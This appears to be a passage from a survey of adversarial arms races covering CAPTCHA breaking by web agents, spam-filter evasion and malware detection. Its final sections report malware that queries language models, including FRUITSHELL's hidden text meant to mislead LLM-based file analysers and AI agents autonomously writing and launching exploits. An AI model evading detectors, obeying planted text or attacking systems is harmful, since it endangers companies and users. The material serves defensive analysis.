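Two later studies suggest that timings from paid volunteers don't transfer directly to ordinary browsing. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), 1,400 people solved 14,000 puzzles of the kinds then used on popular websites. To measure the effect of the setting, the researchers had some people solve the puzzles on their own and others solve them as part of a more natural task, such as creating an account. Solving times didn't always match how people felt about a puzzle. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) followed over 3,600 people using Google's reCAPTCHA v2 for 13 months. Solving times differed between people creating an account and people recovering a password, and also varied with education. The paper concludes that websites should stop using reCAPTCHA v2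 and similar tests.

### The limit that people set

Bursztein and colleagues tested whether crowding the letters more could again make CAPTCHAs much harder for programs than for people. They made six-letter puzzles with eight spacings, from letters that just touched to letters that overlapped by seven pixels. They gave people 2,000 puzzles at each spacing and ran their program on the same spacings. Enough overlap to reduce the program's success rate to nearly zero would have reduced people's to below 20%.

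Longer puzzles have a similar problem. In another of Bursztein and colleagues' tests, people needed about 2.6 seconds to get started and another second for each character. Doubling a puzzle from six characters to twelve would add almost six seconds for each visitor and give them six more chances to make a mistake.

A website also can't make its puzzles as hard as people's average score suggests, because it has to let in nearly everyone, including visitors who can't see well and those reading a second language. In the 2010 study, native English speakers were up to 30% faster than others on puzzles built from English words or word-like strings. An attacker can use the best program available and ignore its failures. One version of the combined program solved only 3.67% of Yahoo's puzzles, taking about eight seconds per attempt on a laptop. One laptop would therefore need about 27,000 attempts,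 or two and a half days, to solve 1,000 puzzles. Websites usually limit attempts from one network address, but that limit is separate from the puzzle.

In *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2005), Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues were already describing a "co-evolutionary arms race" in which CAPTCHAs became harder for genuine users while attackers got better at breaking them.

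### From text to pictures

If making a task harder for machines also makes it harder for people, a designer can look for a different task. In Microsoft's Asirra, visitors had to tell cats from dogs. Less than a year after its release, researchers broke it with a program that had learned to recognise textures. MintEye, in which people had to undistort a picture, was also broken, with 23 lines of code.

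Google's reCAPTCHA v2 shows visitors a grid of pictures and asks them to select those containing, for example, a traffic light. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) reported solving 100% of these puzzles using YOLO, an existing family of models for recognising objects in images. Earlier programs had solved 68% to 71%. The system can set visitors several puzzles before letting them through, but the researchers found no significant difference between the number that people and bots had to solve.

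### Puzzles that test web agents

Newer puzzles require several actions in the right order, such as dragging a piece into place, lining up a slider or clicking icons in a given sequence. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) collected such puzzles to test web agents, programs in which a model that handles both images and text chooses where to click on a web page. The agents worked in a real browser until they finished the task, and did far worse than people. *CaptchaMind* (2026) puts their best result at around 40%.

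That was a large gap as a measure of what AI can do, but it would not have protected a website. By the standards researchers applied to text CAPTCHAs, one that programs solve 40% of the time is thoroughly broken. The better argument for these puzzles is that each attempt costs money. Chellapilla and Simard based their 0.01% figure on the assumption that automatic attempts were nearly free, whereas *CaptchaMind* notes that running commercial models is expensive. The solving service in the 2010 study charged half a cent per puzzle and was right about 84% of the time. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would have to cost less than a quarter of a cent per attempt to be cheaper per correct solution. *CaptchaMind* also tries to overcome this expense by providing 16,000 generated puzzles for training specialised models.

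Agents have improved since 2025. *HLL* (2026) tested models on ten families of puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Copying out text was the easiest task, and several models did it perfectly or nearly so. Clicking icons in order and putting scrambled tiles back in place were much harder on average, although some models did well on them. Claude Opus 4.6 made some mistakes when clicking icons in order or rearranging a board.

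Some of the difficulty comes from how an agent uses its model. In *CaptchaAgent*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the model write down which objects were in the picture, and how many, before reasoning about them or clicking. On the Open CaptchaWorld puzzles, this raised the success rate by 21 to 26 percentage points over a commercial browser agent running the same models. Most of the remaining failures came from counting exactly, judging continuous positions and angles, and carrying out actions in order.

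The gap between people and machines has closed for text CAPTCHAs and narrowed considerably for the newer puzzles. These results don't show that agents have caught up on counting or ordered actions, but people make mistakes too, so an occasional mistake no longer identifies a program. *HLL*'s results don't cover models released after June 2026.

### Solving the puzzle and passing the check

Most of these experiments measured only whether a program gave the right answer. Mori and Malik generated their own test images, Bursztein and colleagues downloaded theirs, and *Open CaptchaWorld* runs on its own platform. A website can also use other evidence to decide whether a visitor is human. Plesner and colleagues found signs that reCAPTCHA v2 relies heavily on cookies and browser history.

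*The End is Nigh* had proposed something similar. It considered timing how long visitors take to answer, but a program can wait before answering. It saw more promise in using reputation, based on information such as a visitor's network address and location, to give easier puzzles to people in good standing and harder ones to suspicious visitors. It warned that only large providers would have enough users and knowledge of network behaviour to do this.

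## What happened to spam in real inboxes

Spam made up about 10% of email in 1998. Georgiou et al. (2008) collected counts from two filtering companies that put it at 49% in June 2003 and 75–80% in 2004. Yet by 2007 only a small fraction reached users of the large email services. Researchers have much better records of what spammers sent than of what people received, and the longest studies use the records of what was sent.

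### Six versions of one filter

SpamAssassin, the free filter whose link checks caught some of Karlberger and colleagues' reworded spam, adds up points from hundreds of rules, such as one that looks for misspellings of "Viagra". Its developers released 25 versions between 2002 and 2010, adding rules for new tricks and dropping ones that no longer helped.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six of those versions, dated from October 2002 to June 2009, on 2,223,353 spam messages sent between 1998 and 2010. The messages came from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter collects using spam traps (addresses that exist only to attract spam).

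They first counted how many of each version's new rules the average spam message matched. The count peaked around the year of the version's release and then fell, except for the 2009 version, which was too recent to show a fall. They also counted matches against all of each version's rules, old and new, to find which version matched each message with the most rules. On that measure, every version except the oldest did best on spam from the year before its release. The January 2007 version was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

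Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers noticed each release and changed their methods. That is probably part of the explanation, but the drop in 2007 has at least two other explanations. The January 2007 rules were compared with the 2009 rules, whose writers had already seen the spam of 2007. The archive also changed. Wang, Irani and Pu report in *Is Email Business Dying?* (2014) that one of Guenter's traps, which accepted mail for a wildcard address, filled up with duplicates in 2006 and that he then disabled it. The mix of spam in the archive could therefore have shifted even if no spammer had changed methods.

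### Which techniques spammers gave up

Guerra and colleagues also compared how common each technique was before and after SpamAssassin had a rule for it. These are some of the largest changes.

| What the rule detects | Year of the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly forged Outlook message identifier | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
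| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer named after its numeric address | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Sending computer with a name typical of a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |

Guerra and colleagues list ten techniques that declined sharply. Four were faults in dates or message identifiers, which a programmer could fix quickly. Most of the others were choices of wording or format, such as subject lines in capitals, and were just as easy to drop. Of the ten growing techniques they list, five concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the receiving server. Spammers were moving to networks of infected home computers in these years, and these machines were usually recognizable as home computers. Spammers probably kept these traits because removing them would have meant finding better machines to send from.

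A spam technique can also survive because a single SpamAssassin rule may add only one or two of the 5 points needed to block a message.

It is hard to prove that a filter rule caused a spam technique to decline. In their 2006 study *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb noticed that spammers started hiding words with HTML, the formatting code of web pages, in 2003 and then slowly gave it up. They guessed that filters were responsible. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules against the trick first appeared in 2004, and took this as support. But the decline began at the end of 2003, before the version with those rules came out in June 2004, so other filters may have started blocking the trick earlier.

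Microsoft's figures for Hotmail, its free email service, are self-reported, but they allow a better comparison because they cover two similar tricks at one provider over the same period. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail used numeric codes in place of ordinary letters. Legitimate senders almost never do this, so filters could spot it easily, and by 2004 the share was zero. Meanwhile, the share that broke up words with invisible HTML tags, which were harder for filters to detect, rose from 7% to 15%.

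Pu and Webb sorted 495 SpamAssassin tests by what happened to them over the years. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis with 169,274 spam messages that South African servers received between 2003 and 2007.

| What happened to the technique | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | 48% | 51% |
| Persisted | 13% | 31% |
| Fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern | 39% | 18% |

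The agreement on the first row is weaker than it looks. Pu and Webb had not published the rules they used to sort the tests, so Irwin and Friedman had to write their own. Their definition of "died out" includes tests that hardly ever matched anything, so some of these techniques may never have been common.

### Old spam that spammers kept sending

Guerra and colleagues then recorded which of the six versions would have blocked each message. They used a clustering program to group messages that similar sets of versions would have blocked, and it found four groups. The table shows the percentage of each group that each version blocked.

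| Group | Share of archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised, familiar spam | 41% | 57 | 79 | 83 | 88 | 98 | 97 |
| Spam that spread around 2004 | 36% | 7 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 100 | 99 |
| Spam that spread after 2007 | 12% | 18 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Spam mostly from before 2002 | 11% | 17 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 33 | 0 |

The 2002 rules would have blocked about 30% of the archive and the 2009 rules about 87%, with each group weighted by its size. SpamAssassin would have done better in normal use, when it also checks blocklists of known spammers. The researchers had to switch those off because the lists change constantly and nobody had kept complete copies of the old ones.

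The 2009 version of the filter missed all the spam in the oldest group. Guerra and colleagues think that earlier filters had dealt with this spam and that developers then dropped the rules for it as it became rare. Developers seem to have written rules mainly for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total. By 2010 the oldest group was growing slightly again. In Dalvi and colleagues' simulated game, spammers also returned to old words once the filter had forgotten them. Guerra and colleagues suggest running old and new filters together. Their data gives some support for this, since in 2010 the newest of the six versions did best on only 60% of spam.

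The kind of spam that spread around 2004 still made up almost half of the total in 2010, even though up-to-date rules had blocked nearly all of it for three years. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers relied on old bulk-mailing software or still believed that it worked. Sending was also so cheap that a spammer could profit from the few recipients whose filters were out of date. A spam trap records messages whether or not a filter would have blocked them, so the archive cannot show how much of this mail anyone saw.

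The study also has no control group of equally common techniques that no filter targeted. Developers write rules for whatever is common, and many common things later become rarer anyway, as the "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards did. Even so, the way techniques disappeared and were replaced fits what engineers saw elsewhere. Tests run for TREC, a US government-supported programme for comparing search and filtering software, found that filters did about equally well on old and new spam, but that filters trained on recent mail did much better than filters trained a few weeks earlier. Spammers may have been rotating through tricks without getting better at evasion overall.

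### The rise and fall of image spam

Spammers could evade every word-based rule by putting the advertisement in a picture. According to Kaspersky, a Russian security company, they tested this in 2003 and 2004. But making a different picture for each copy of the email took too many resources, and most went back to HTML tricks.

Two years later, the method spread quickly. IronPort, a company that sold filters, said image spam had grown from less than 1% of spam in June 2005 to more than 12% in June 2006. It also claimed that 78% of image spam passed "first and second generation" filters, according to Out-Law's *Spam volumes rocket as images bypass filters says security firm*. IronPort had an interest in persuading customers that their old filters had failed. By January 2007, the company put image spam at 33% of all spam, according to iTnews' *No slowing growth of image spam in 2006*. *Filtering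 Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* gives a similar rise, from 10% to 35% during 2006, and attributes it to how well filters were handling text.

Spammers and email providers responded to each other quickly. Spammers first linked to pictures on the web, so email providers stopped displaying linked pictures automatically. Spammers then attached the pictures to the message. Filters learned to recognise known attachments, so spammers altered a few pixels in every copy. When filters began to use software that reads text in images, spammers covered the text with random patterns. Biggio and Roli note that these patterns were similar to those in CAPTCHAs.

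Like CAPTCHA designers, spammers now needed text that people could read but programs could not. Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) describes a disguise using awkward fonts that seems to have died out because recipients couldn't read it either. In August 2006 spammers began using animated images. Engineers later trained detectors to recognise spam images by their visual features.

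IBM reported that image spam peaked at more than 40% of all spam in the winter of 2006–07 and had almost stopped by the summer. IronPort saw a slower decline, from 33% to about 20% in the two months to June 2007, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Image Attachments for Spam Decline* (2007). By then some spammers had started putting their images on websites again.

Better filters were only part of the reason. Threatpost later noted that most image spam in 2007 promoted penny stocks. The senders bought cheap shares, promoted them to raise the price, and then sold. On 8 March 2007 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspended trading in 35 companies whose shares spammers had been promoting. Schonfeld (2007), in *Remarks at "Operation Spamalot" Press Conference*, explained that the agency usually suspended one company at a time. According to Consumerist's *SEC Cracking Down On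 Stock Spam* (2007), stock spam fell by 30%, and the security company Symantec attributed the drop to the suspensions, which had made such spam less profitable.

Kiplinger's *Stock-Scam Crackdown* gave a less favorable account, reporting that stock promotions still made up 20% of all spam (about 70 million messages a week on the SEC's earlier estimate) and that 38 of the 39 companies suspended by then were trading again. A 30% drop in stock spam also cannot explain why image spam nearly vanished. Filters had probably removed most of the advantage of using images, and the suspensions reduced the profits of the spammers who used them most.

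Image spam returned in October 2008 and again in April 2009, each time reaching about 13% of spam in IBM's weekly count. The 2009 senders were selling drugs and sent a small trial in March before the main mailing. Image spam returned again in December 2013, when senders reused identical pictures for six days on average. IBM's researchers wondered whether the spammers were hoping that filters could no longer catch it.

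Hardly any of this image spam appears in the Spam Archive. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of its messages had image attachments in any year. IBM and IronPort measured different mail from what the traps collected, and may have counted images differently, but the gap is a reason to be careful with any history of spam that relies on one archive.

### How large providers changed the contest

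The text of a message is the part a spammer can change most easily, so large providers came to rely more on evidence about the sender. A receiving server can see the network address of the computer contacting it, and a provider can record how much spam that address has sent before. Spammers responded by renting botnets, networks of infected computers, which gave them thousands of addresses with no record of sending spam. One botnet operator in the mid-2000s charged $3 per computer per month. Other spammers bought enough capacity to send tens of millions of messages from one address in the hour before blocklists added it.

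Authentication lets a provider check which domain (the part of an address after the @) is responsible for a message. In DKIM, one of the main systems, the domain adds a cryptographic signature to its mail. This doesn't stop spam by itself. When Microsoft released its Sender ID system in 2004, spammers initially used it more than legitimate senders did, because anyone can register a new domain and authenticate it. But authentication makes it harder for a spammer to pose as a bank, and it lets the provider track a domain's reputation. In February 2024, Google began to require authentication from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts.

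Providers also pooled their users' judgments about which messages were spam. Microsoft had trained its first filter on mail labelled by 20 people and left it unchanged for months. By 2007, more than 100,000 Hotmail volunteers were labelling messages every day, and engineers could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour.

If a spammer needs ten hours to send a mailing and the provider learns to recognise it after one, at most a tenth of the messages can get through, however good the disguise was at the start. Kaspersky says that spammers in 2005 tried to finish their mailings before filters could react, but that by 2006 most filters had become fast enough.

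A spammer can avoid this by making every copy different, but then every copy also has to get past the learned filter. Spammers opened Hotmail accounts, sent test messages to them until one arrived, and watched those accounts during the real mailing. Microsoft's engineers found that some new filtering techniques had worked well on old mail but lost their advantage within a week of release.

Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If both numbers are right, up to 15 million unwanted messages still get through every day. Google has not published the data behind this claim, and it can count only the missed spam it learns about, mostly from users' reports. The 99.9% figure also doesn't measure how many legitimate messages Gmail blocks.

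Spammers have also submitted false reports. Elie Bursztein, the CAPTCHA researcher who went on to lead Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that some groups had tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts in a few months around the end of 2017. Unlike the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which made the filter block legitimate mail, these attempts were meant to get the spammers' own mail delivered. He didn't say how much spam got through as a result.

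### What a spammer earned

To measure the income from a spam campaign, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet for *Spamalytics* (2008). They changed the links in some of its messages to point to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy, which recorded attempts to buy but took no money.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | about 348 million |
| Messages that receiving servers accepted | about 83 million |
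| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

The 28 orders came to about $2,732, or roughly $8 for every million messages. At the response rate Graham had assumed in 2002, Storm's campaign would have had more than 5,000 buyers. Kanich and colleagues reported that spammers for hire charged just under $80 per million messages in 2008, about ten times what the campaign earned. They therefore suspected that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy's spam themselves instead of selling the service. The study covered one botnet over 26 days, and 28 sales is a small number to generalise from.

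With margins this thin, any interruption can hurt the business. In November 2008, internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled several large botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight, but returned to its old level by the following spring.

Spammers' banks were harder to replace. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed the links in spam for drugs, fake luxury goods and software, and placed test orders to see where the money went. Three banks handled the payments for 95% of the goods in the study. A spammer can register another domain in minutes, but finding another bank that will accept this kind of business takes much longer. The SEC's suspensions had also worked by disrupting sales rather than blocking messages.

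Microsoft and US authorities shut down the Rustock botnet, one of the largest sources of spam, in March 2011. Spam's share of email fell throughout 2012 to its lowest level in five years, according to Kaspersky figures cited by Wang and colleagues. By 2024 Kaspersky counted a little under half of all email as spam, well below the 90% that some counts had reached at the peak. Filters, takedowns and advertisers' move to social networks probably all contributed, but nobody has separated their effects.

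### Spam written by language models

A language model can reword every copy of a spam message at almost no cost, and without the clumsy phrasing that used to give spam away. *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often spammers were using language models. The researchers used messages that Barracuda, an email security company, had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they treated the earlier messages as human-written and used them to train a detector to distinguish human writing from a language model's.

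By April 2025, language models had written an estimated 51% of the spam. The estimate was only 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and asks for money. The generated messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes. Some were rewordings of each other, as if the senders were testing different versions.

Barracuda had already caught every message in the sample, so the study can't show whether generated spam gets past filters more often. There are reasons to expect only a modest effect on bulk spam. Rewording defeats systems that look for copies of a known message, and it removes spelling mistakes that count against the sender. But it doesn't help a sender who has a bad reputation or links to a blocklisted website, and filters already relied heavily on those checks when Karlberger and colleagues tried replacing words with synonyms in 2007.

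### Bulk spam and targeted fraud

Judging by what reaches people's inboxes, defenders have been winning against bulk spam since the mid-2000s. Spammers still send billions of messages a day, but they have to send so many that providers can learn from the first ones to arrive. At $8 per million messages, spammers also can't afford to put much work into each one.

Targeted fraud is harder to filter than bulk spam. The FBI received 21,442 complaints about business email compromise in 2024, with reported losses of $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per complaint. A fraudster with that much to gain can spend days studying one company and then send a single email. The email may have no link to check and no suspicious wording, and there may be no earlier copy for anyone to have reported. If the fraudster has broken into a supplier's real account, the message also passes authentication and comes from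 an address with years of good history.

The FBI's figures include only successful frauds that someone reported, so they can't be used to calculate what share of attempts filters stop. But the losses are large enough to show that blocking nearly all spam by volume doesn't prevent most of the harm email can do. Companies usually protect themselves against fake invoices by requiring someone to phone the supplier before changing where the money goes.

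## What happened to malware detection in use

Malware detection has turned out much like spam filtering. Security products stop nearly all the malware that circulates widely, but intruders who choose specific targets still get in, often without using any file that a detector would need to classify.

### From one list to several layers

At first, an antivirus product was little more than a list of signatures on the customer's computer. An analyst wrote a signature for each new virus, and the vendor sent it out in the next update. A delay of some weeks did little harm while new viruses were rare and spread slowly. Polymorphic malware made the delay a serious problem, because malware writers could produce new copies faster than analysts could write signatures for them. Malware writers who bought the product to test against it also had the whole list.

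Vendors responded by moving part of the detector to their own servers. The product sends details of an unfamiliar file to the vendor and gets a verdict back, so a file that infects one customer can be blocked for the others almost immediately. Another reason for the change, according to *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026) from the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, is that malware authors can't adapt as quickly to new rules they can't see. The vendor also learns how common each file is. A polymorphic copy found on only one computer looks suspicious for that reason alone, but so does a program that a small company wrote for its own use.

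A server that recognises known files cannot protect the first victim of a new one. Learned classifiers catch some of these new files. According to BlackBerry (2019), which had just bought the antivirus company Cylance, nearly every security vendor used machine learning by 2019.

Scanners struggled with encrypted code and with code that attackers never saved to disk, so products also began to use behavioural analysis on the customer's own computer. For example, they can stop a program that starts encrypting the user's documents one after another. Many companies also use endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what programs do on every machine so that staff can notice and investigate an intrusion.

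Vendors kept the old layers when they added new ones. AV-Comparatives' test gives a rough idea of what each layer contributes, because the laboratory scans every malicious file without an internet connection, scans it again with one, and then runs the files that the scans missed. The table shows how many of 10,000 malicious files got past each product at each stage, for six of the 20 home products.

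| Product | Missed by offline scan | Missed by online scan | Infected the computer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 240 | 240 | 6 | 4 |
| Kaspersky | 790 | 220 | 3 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 1,080 | 190 | 7 | 3 |
| McAfee | 1,390 | 80 | 3 | 14 |
| Trend Micro | 1,440 | 660 | 91 | 8 |
| Panda | 4,390 | 1,180 | 83 | 54 |

Some products depend on the vendor's servers much more than others. McAfee's scanner missed 17 times as many files without them as with them, while Bitdefender's did equally well either way. The first column shows offline scans, which may use a learned classifier as well as signatures. Once the files that its scanners had missed started to run, each product stopped most of them.

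### What the 2026 tests found

The 20 products in AV-Comparatives' test protected the computer from between 99.09% and 99.98% of the malicious files and raised between 2 and 54 false alarms. AV-Comparatives reports false alarms as counts, not as a share of the harmless files tested. F-Secure and TotalAV each let two malicious files through and raised 19 false alarms, while Kaspersky let three through and raised two false alarms. Panda raised the most false alarms and had the second-worst protection rate. So a product that raises more false alarms doesn't necessarily catch more malware.

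AV-TEST, a German laboratory, tested 16 business security products in March and April. Selinger (2026), in *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies*, reports that seven of them stopped all of nearly 25,000 malicious files. Three others missed only some of the newest malware in the test, detecting 99.2% to 99.8% of it.

AV-TEST also copied almost 1.5 million harmless files onto the computers, and several products wrongly flagged just one, a false positive rate of about 0.00007%. At that rate, the invented company that got 9,990 false alarms from a million files would expect fewer than one. The rate might be higher for the company's in-house programs, because a vendor has probably seen most of the harmless files that a laboratory can collect.

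### Why intruders still get past products that score 99.9%

Testers can only use malware that somebody has already found. AV-Comparatives used data on what was infecting users to help choose recent, widespread files, which is sensible for a test of home products. But a file written to break into one company will never be widespread. In its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), which uses malicious web addresses, AV-Comparatives warns that a perfect score covers only the widespread samples in the test. That test had about 200 cases, so a product that blocked all of them could plausibly miss 1.5% of similar attacks. The laboratory also keeps Windows and other software fully up to date, while plenty of companies take longer to install updates. Its staff dropped many of the malicious sites they found because those sites could do nothing to a fully updated computer.

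The files were also not very new. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting them in early February and tested the products in early March with their latest updates, so vendors had about a month to learn about even the newest files. Most of AV-TEST's files had been circulating for some days, and Selinger notes that vendors should have known about them. A product that learns to block a file within a day would do very well on either test, but it wouldn't protect anyone the file infected in its first hour.

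Attackers can also test a file against detectors and release it only once it passes. There is some dispute about how easy this is. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk on attacking real systems, Carlini says outsiders have almost no chance to query malware detectors and no knowledge of the features or the model. This description fits the part of a detector that runs on the vendor's servers, where each test may also give the vendor a copy of the file, better than the part that runs on a computer the attacker owns. An attacker may not need to test against every product either, because ten of the 20 products in AV-Comparatives' test share three engines. A file that gets past Avast's scanner has a good chance of getting past AVG's and Norton's.

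Some malware authors are careless about where they test. Google's analysts found that a single user had submitted many slightly different samples of a malware family called HONESTCUE to VirusTotal. The February 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* suggests that this user may have been checking what antivirus products could detect. The submissions gave Google a record of the malware's development.

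Even a very low miss rate adds up over many attempts. Microsoft's product let through 7 files in 10,000. If attackers tried 1,000 different files against a company over a year, and each independently had that chance of getting through, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9993<sup>1000</sup>, or about 50%. The company would have to rely on its other defences to stop any file the product missed.

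### The Cylance case

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied on machine learning more than most, used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. On 18 July 2019, two researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced that they had found a way past it. By studying a copy of the product, they had discovered that it treated certain harmless-looking content as such strong evidence of safety that this content could outweigh everything malicious about a file.

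The researchers reported that their bypass worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. SecurityWeek gives the figure for the larger set as over 83%. The analysis, attack and blog post took them about a week. They withheld some details to prevent abuse but didn't warn Cylance before publishing.

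BlackBerry Cylance investigated the method and disputed the researchers' description of it as "universal". According to the company's statement, which a reseller reposted as *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, the attack got past one of several anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company corrected the scoring on its own servers, then prepared a new version of the software for customers' computers.

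The CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for software flaws, then looked at the claim. Its vulnerability note of 1 August 2019 describes simple changes that worked on most known malicious files, which is closer to the researchers' account than to the company's. The note lists versions from before 21 July as affected, so the company had a first fix within about three days. The center also published the company's statement that it had "fully remediated" the flaw and sent the fix to customers automatically, but a vendor's statement is weaker evidence than an outsider's test of the new version.

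The flaw may have come from an attempt to avoid false positives. SC Media suggests that Cylance's programmers had made an exception for certain legitimate programs. If so, the product had much the same weakness as Lowd and Meek's maximum-entropy spam filter, which gave a few innocent words too much weight.

The researchers measured whether altered files fooled the classifier, but they didn't establish how much damage the files would have done on a computer with other layers of protection. Still, the case shows that laboratory attacks of this kind can work on a product that companies had bought, and that the vendor could fix this particular weakness quickly. In its response, BlackBerry said its models needed periodic retraining and predicted that attackers would keep looking for weaknesses in them.

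### Going around the detector

Someone who steals a password, or a browser session in which the user has already logged in, can enter a company's cloud services as that user without running a malicious file on the company's computers. A malware classifier on those computers then has nothing to detect. According to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026), which summarises research by the security company Acronis, a stolen session may not even trigger a new request for a second login code.

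Intruders also use software that their targets trust. IT departments install remote-management tools to repair computers from a distance, and an intruder who takes over one of these tools can control the same computers. Acronis looked at more than 1.8 million machines running its own management software and found at least one other such tool on 63.1% of them. These are Acronis's customers, so other companies may have fewer, but the tools are so common that if a detector blocked them all, most of its alarms would be false.

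A campaign called TamperedChef went further and offered programs, such as PDF editors, that worked as advertised but also carried malicious functions. The programs had valid code-signing certificates, which cryptographically identify a program's publisher. The operators obtained the certificates through a series of shell companies registered in the United States. When an issuer revoked one certificate, the operators got another through a different company.

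The most direct method is to switch the security product off, which makes its detection rate irrelevant. Acronis found that a ransomware group called The Gentlemen maintained tools that its affiliates could use to disable EDR software. The LockBit 5.0 ransomware has a version for servers that each run many virtual machines. It can shut those machines down and encrypt their files from outside, and security software inside a virtual machine can't respond because it stops running when the machine does. An attacker generally needs a good deal of access, such as administrator privileges, before any of this works, so earlier layers of defense have usually had a chance to notice the intrusion.

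These methods have drawbacks for attackers. The TamperedChef operators had to keep setting up companies, and stolen passwords stop working when their owners change them. Attackers may go around classifiers partly because classifiers have become hard to beat, but stealing a password would be attractive even if every antivirus product were useless, because it gives the intruder the same access as an employee.

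### Malware that calls a language model

Language models could in theory write a different version of a malicious program for each victim during an attack. In 2025, Google found the first malware that called a language model while running, and its analysts separated what they had seen in attacks from what looked like experiments. The table draws on Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) and, for HONESTCUE, on the February 2026 edition.

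| Malware | What the language model does | Google's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands to collect documents and system details | Used in real attacks |
| QUIETVAULT | Helps to search an infected computer for passwords and keys | Used in real attacks |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code to avoid detection | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts that copy and encrypt files | Proof of concept |
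| HONESTCUE | Writes code that downloads the next piece of malware | Probably a proof of concept |

When a Russian government-backed group used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, it was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The model only wrote commands that a programmer could have put in the file beforehand. PROMPTFLUX was closer to the self-rewriting malware people had feared, and one version prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire code every hour. But some of its features were unfinished, and Google judged that it couldn't yet break into a computer or network. Self-rewriting malware may be hard to build partly because rewriting a program can break it. Many of the programs rewritten in *LLMalMorph* stopped working properly.

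FRUITSHELL, which Google also saw in real attacks, targets the detector more directly. It contains hidden text meant to mislead security systems that use language models to examine files.

Attackers have also used language models for a more ordinary purpose, writing filler code. The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian groups sent to Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless code that a language model had probably written to hide the malicious part, much as spammers add words like "lunch" and "Thursday" to a message. The filler was conspicuous. LONGSTREAM checked whether the computer was on daylight saving time in 32 places, and comments in CANFAIL's code identified the parts that did nothing.

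There is little evidence about how well detectors handled these malware families. Google said that Play Protect, the scanner built into most Android phones, automatically blocks known versions of PROMPTSPY, an Android program that uses Gemini to decide where to tap on the screen. That doesn't show how well it would detect a new version. Analysts evidently found all of these families eventually, but their reports can't include malware that nobody has found. And they found PROMPTSTEAL after a group had used it in Ukraine, so its discovery doesn't show that detectors could block it.

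Malware that depends on an outside model gives defenders something else to monitor, its traffic to AI services. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Begin Using LLM Models to Develop “Intelligent Malware”* (2025), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency team, advises organisations to monitor this traffic and to rely more on behavioural detection. Google was also able to shut down accounts and other resources behind several of these programs because they used its model. Attackers can avoid that by running a model themselves. One espionage group installed a model on computers it had broken into, according to DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă*, a Romanian news report on Google's September 2026 findings.

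The larger change during 2026 was that AI agents took over some of the work of running attacks. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that, in September, Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets. By mid-November, Google had evidence of one from an attacker's exposed server. The server ran a group of AI agents that compared web software before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack without a person's involvement, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). In a ransomware attack on European schools that Bitdefender investigated, a person did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* calls it the first such case the company had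 handled.

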